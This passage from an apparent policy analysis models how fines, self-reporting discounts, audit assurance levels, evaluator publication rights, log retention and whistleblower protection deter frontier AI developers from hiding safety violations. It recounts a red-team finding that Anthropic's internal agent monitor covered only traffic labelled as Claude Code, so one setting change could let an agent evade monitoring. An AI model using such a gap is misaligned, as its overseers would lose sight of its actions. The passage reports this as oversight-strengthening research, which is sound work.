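The discount for confessing can also be too generous. A developer breaks the rule if it gains more than the lower of two amounts, the reduced fine for confessing (r) and the expected fine for staying silent (p × s). If the reduced fine is only $20 million, a violation worth $30 million becomes profitable. If confessing is free, every violator confesses and the fine deters nobody.

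In California, reducing fines for developers who report their own violations would give them little incentive to report, because the expected fine is already small. With a 10% chance of detection, a developer that hides a violation faces an expected fine of at most $100,000. If filing a report costs $200,000 in staff time and scrutiny, as in the earlier example, the developer would stay silent even if the state waived the whole fine.

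### Safe harbours

Aviation regulators protect people from sanctions when they report incidents. LawAI suggests that the EU could create a similar safe harbour for AI developers. Currently, reporting an incident under the Code of Practice is not an admission of wrongdoing, but it doesn't protect the developer from a fine for what it did. In a softer version of the safe harbour, the AI Office would presume that developers that report all their incidents are acting in good faith, and concentrate on monitoring rather than fining them.

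A safe harbour makes most sense for incidents that a careful developer could not have prevented, where a fine would only discourage the report. But it also protects careless developers. Suppose skipping a safeguard saves a developer $5 million but leads to an incident one time in five. If the developer has to pay $50 million for each incident it reports, it expects to pay $10 million, so it installs the safeguard. With full immunity, it pays nothing for the incidents it reports, so it skips the safeguard and reports any incident that follows.

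The state could offer immunity only to developers that had followed their own safety frameworks, and a reduced fine to the rest. A developer unsure whether it had been careful enough might then hesitate to report, so the reduced fine has to be lower than the expected cost of hiding the incident. The state should also give little or no discount for incidents that others have already noticed, such as the Hugging Face break-in.

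### What outside auditors can establish

Legislators can raise fines only so far, because a developer can't pay more than it has. The alternative is to raise the chance of detection, which depends heavily on the kind of audit. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to rate how much confidence an audit justifies.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors can find | What they may miss | Rough cost |
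|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model, and a few internal documents | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to a model's internals, samples of logs, staff interviews | Careless practices; cherry-picked results | Hidden training runs; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
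| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, hardware checks, surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has foreseen | Several million dollars a year |

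Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, if significant investment began soon.

At AAL-1 and AAL-2, auditors assume that the developer is not actively deceiving them. These audits can catch honest mistakes, and AAL-2 can catch the selective reporting described earlier, but neither does much to deter a developer determined to lie. Suppose a developer gains $50 million by deliberately hiding a fault, and auditors would find it 2% of the time at AAL-1, 20% at AAL-2 and 80% at AAL-3. To deter the developer, the penalty would have to exceed $2.5 billion at AAL-1, $250 million at AAL-2 or $62.5 million at AAL-3. An AAL-3 audit costs more, but it lowers the necessary fine to one that a legislature might actually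 pass.

An auditor who assesses one model correctly can still be wrong about the company, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. For example, the public version of a model may be well protected while an internal version with wider permissions is not. Even a correct conclusion may become outdated when the developer changes a filter or gives the model a new tool. At AAL-3, certificates would therefore weaken automatically after a material change.

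If a developer refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do. This applies the unraveling argument to documents and has the same weakness, since it works only if the auditor knows that the document exists. Records of the developer's computing use can help. If they show a large training run with no corresponding model, the auditor knows what to ask for.

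### Publication rights in embedded assessments

In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators work with access like an employee's. Charnock and colleagues describe the first one, from March 2026, in which a member of METR's staff spent three weeks attacking the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. One weakness was that the system monitored only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, so changing a single setting could let an agent's traffic avoid monitoring altogether. An evaluator without access to the infrastructure would have had trouble finding this weakness.

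How much the public learns depends on what the evaluators may publish. Charnock and colleagues set out four options:

- nothing, not even that the assessment took place;
- a statement of who carried it out, when and for what purpose;
- a summary of the findings, the access the evaluators had and what they recommend;
- a detailed report that includes the methods and evidence.

The agreement may also contain an exit clause, which lets the developer block the findings but not the statement that an assessment took place. If a favourable report replaces the clean test log in the basic game, 90% of safe developers and 30% of unsafe ones receive one, and a favourable report raises the probability of safety from 50% to 75%. If developers veto every unfavourable report, a reader who sees only the statement should put the probability at 12.5%, the same as if the evaluators had published their unfavourable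 conclusion, so the veto hides only the details.

The result is different if the developer can hide the whole assessment. Suppose only half of developers host an assessment, and readers don't know which. A developer that publishes no report may then have received a bad one or never been assessed, so the probability of safety falls only to 39%. Requiring the statement therefore makes a large difference if an agreement includes a veto.

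Developers may also block some favourable reports to protect their security. If they block a fifth of favourable reports for this reason, a missing report lowers the probability of safety to 27% instead of 12.5%. To confirm the reason for blocking a report, an overseer could ask someone the developer trusts.

A veto can also make the published reports less reliable. An evaluator who expects the developer to block a harsh report may soften it to get something published. If evaluators turned a third of their unfavourable reports into favourable ones, a favourable report would raise the probability of safety only to 64%. The deployer in the basic game needs a probability above two thirds, so it would no longer adopt the model even after a favourable report.

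Unmarked redactions are harder for readers to interpret than a blocked report. In the OpenAI investigation, the company could redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the scope and terms, but METR and Redwood Research explained how much the redactions mattered. METR's broader report on several developers, which included findings from its Anthropic assessment, did not mark every omission. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes another arrangement, in which evaluators could publish their work after the company had reviewed and possibly redacted it, and the company wrote its own summary of their key findings.

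Dario Amodei has proposed letting developers redact security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive and third-party confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. The exemption for commercially sensitive information could be stretched too far, since almost any serious fault could lose the developer customers. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to keep editorial control, publish detailed reports at least quarterly, and say whether any redaction affects their conclusions. They also suggest letting evaluators send a largely unredacted report to a government body if a serious problem remains unresolved, so that a developer that kept a finding from the public could not also keep it from the regulator.

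### Whether developers act on the findings

Finding a fault does little good if no one acts on it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* collected 1,120 findings from 449 outside evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026. Of the adverse findings about identifiable models or developers, 179 met its criteria for significant risk. For 154 of these (86%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate response that the developer had publicly linked to the finding. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings that the researchers could track, but took binding action in only one case.

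Developers did not necessarily ignore 86% of the serious findings, because a company may fix a fault without announcing it or crediting the evaluator who found it. But customers can't tell whether the company quietly fixed a fault or left it alone. Having only one case of binding action is more worrying for deterrence, because a developer that expects no consequences has no reason to fear detection.

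Developers could be required to prove that they have fixed a fault. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes that the developer document its corrections and submit them to both the evaluator and the body that supervises evaluators. The evaluator would then retest the model and check that the corrections hadn't caused related problems. Both the developer and the supervising body would receive the full findings, so the developer could not hide them by keeping the only complete copy.

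### Who pays and chooses the auditor

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced the 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards. Developers carried out 68% of them internally, and some outside evaluators received funding from the developers they helped to evaluate. The paper covers only funding that organisations disclose.

An auditor that depends on a developer's money has a reason to hide bad news. If it earns $1 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for five years by writing favourable reports, it could lose $5 million by reporting a serious fault. If there is a 10% chance that somebody later exposes the omission, the penalty has to exceed $50 million to deter the auditor from hiding the fault, and a penalty that large would bankrupt many small evaluation groups. Removing the incentive is easier, for example by having developers pay into a common fund that a regulator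 uses to hire auditors and assign them to developers.

Illinois's SB 315 instead requires large developers to "annually retain a third party" to audit their compliance (quoted in Charnock et al.). This guarantees an audit, but the developer still hires the auditor, so it can look for a lenient one and drop one that is too strict.

Brundage and colleagues propose keeping auditors independent through standard contract terms, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods before staff can move between auditors and developers. They also propose a body to supervise the auditors and withdraw accreditation from bad ones, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies. At AAL-3, they would bar auditors from taking payment from the companies they audit.

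Timing can also bias the results. Charnock and colleagues warn that developers who choose when assessments take place may invite evaluators when they expect to do well. Unannounced visits avoid this and show how staff work on an ordinary day. Food and nuclear inspectors already use them, but an AI developer may need some notice to arrange secure access.

### Investigation powers and preserved evidence

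Contracts with auditors work only while the developer cooperates, but public authorities can compel cooperation. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the European Commission can now demand documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation and require a developer to reduce a risk. Detailed rules on these evaluations, including the role of independent experts, came into force on 10 August (Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*). According to CMS, the draft rules would have let the Commission ask for a model's source code, its weights and access to the infrastructure that hosts it. A developer that refuses access can be fined up to 3% of turnover, the same as for other breaches.

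California's justice department and other agencies have general powers to investigate, but LawAI argues that AI incidents require additional powers. LawAI proposes letting Cal OES compel records and testimony and publish its findings.

Investigators also need the evidence to still exist when they arrive. Suppose each year there is a 10% chance that a complaint, a former employee's account or something else prompts an investigation. If a developer can delete its logs after one year, the chance of detection is 10%. If it has to keep them for the five years that LawAI recommends, the chance rises to 41%, and the penalty needed to deter hiding the $50 million fault falls from $500 million to about $122 million. Storing logs is cheap compared with audits, so requiring developers to keep them longer may be one of the least expensive ways to raise the chance of detection.

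SB 53 already requires developers to keep some information for five years, but only what they redact from their published documents, so the rule doesn't require them to keep incident logs. A broader rule would also need a heavy penalty for deleting evidence. If the fine for deleting logs were lower than the fine for the violation they would prove, a guilty developer would delete them.

### Employees who speak up

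Employees may see what outside auditors miss. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) cites an estimate that whistleblowers expose 40% of fraud in other industries, while internal audits find 16.5%. The estimate is about fraud and compares whistleblowers with companies' own auditors, so it doesn't show that whistleblowers would find more AI safety problems than a good outside audit.

The chance that somebody speaks up depends on how many people know. Suppose 20 employees know about a hidden fault, and each has a 2% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reports it is 33%. If better whistleblower protection raises each person's chance to 5%, the chance of at least one report rises to 64%. If only three people know, that chance is 6% with the weaker protection and 14% with the stronger. A developer with something to hide can therefore make a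 report less likely by restricting who knows, and this will become easier if AI agents take over more of the work.

SB 53 protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risk. It bans retaliation, provides for anonymous reporting and lets employees ask a court to stop reprisals, according to California Workplace Law Blog's *Senate Bill 53* (2025). Ganz and Koch recommend several further protections that suit the AI industry:

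- **Outside evaluators.** The law should also protect contractors and the staff of testing organisations.
- **Routine safety work.** A company could argue that a safety researcher who reported a danger was only doing their job and so was not a whistleblower. The law should rule this out.
- **Shares.** Self-reported figures put median pay for Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, with roughly half of it in equity, so compensation for a lost job should cover equity too.
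- **Visas.** Foreign employees may lose the right to stay in the country along with their job, and should get temporary permission to remain.

They would also make the employer prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have treated the employee the same way anyway, once the employee has shown that the disclosure contributed to the treatment.

Brundage and colleagues suggest paying rewards at the highest level of assurance. If a state paid them out of fines, the size of the fine would limit the reward it could offer. A tenth of California's maximum fine is $100,000, less than a fifth of that engineer's annual pay. A tenth of a $300 million fine would be $30 million, enough to make up for a lost career.

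### A worked check of one reporting regime

To see whether penalties, audits and discounts work together, suppose a developer with a turnover of $10 billion could gain $50 million by breaking a safety rule. If it hides the violation and the state finds out, the state fines it 3% of turnover, or $300 million. Each year the state audits half of developers, chosen at random, and when an audited developer is hiding a violation, the auditors find it half the time. Employees or victims separately expose 20% of hidden violations.

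The violation stays hidden with probability 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6, so the chance of detection is 40%, and hiding costs the developer $120 million on average. If it reports the violation instead, it pays a reduced fine and loses another $20 million in staff time and business. The reduced fine has to meet two conditions:

- Reporting must cost less than hiding, so the reduced fine must be below $100 million.
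- Reporting must cost more than the developer gained from the violation, so the reduced fine must be above $30 million.

A reduced fine of $75 million meets both. The table shows what happens when one part of the regime changes. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Regime | Chance of detection | Average cost of hiding | Cost of reporting | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 40% | 120 | 95 | Obeys the rule |
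| Full immunity for reporting | 40% | 120 | 20 | Breaks the rule and reports it |
| Weak audits that find 10% of hidden violations | 24% | 72 | 95 | Obeys the rule, but would hide a violation |
| Weak audits and a reduced fine of 40 | 24% | 72 | 60 | Obeys the rule |
| California's maximum fine, waived for reporting | 40% | 0.4 | 20 | Breaks the rule and hides it |

The third row matters because even developers that mean to obey sometimes commit violations by mistake. With weak audits, a reduced fine of $75 million is too high to persuade those developers to come forward, so the state has to lower it. Today's audits are probably closer to the weak ones, since neither AAL-1 nor AAL-2 is designed to catch deliberate deception. A state that copied the $75 million figure without the stronger audits would receive few reports and might wrongly conclude there was little to report.

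The regime also fails if breaking the rule is worth much more. Suppose the developer gains $150 million by breaking it, perhaps by getting a model to market before a competitor's. Hiding the violation costs only $120 million on average, so the developer breaks the rule whatever the discount. Auditing every developer instead of half would raise the chance of detection to 60% and the average cost of hiding to $180 million. With a reduced fine of $140 million, the developer would again obey the rule and would report an accidental violation. If the gain is above $300 million, the fine can't deter the developer even if detection is certain, so the state needs the power to stop the developer from using the model.
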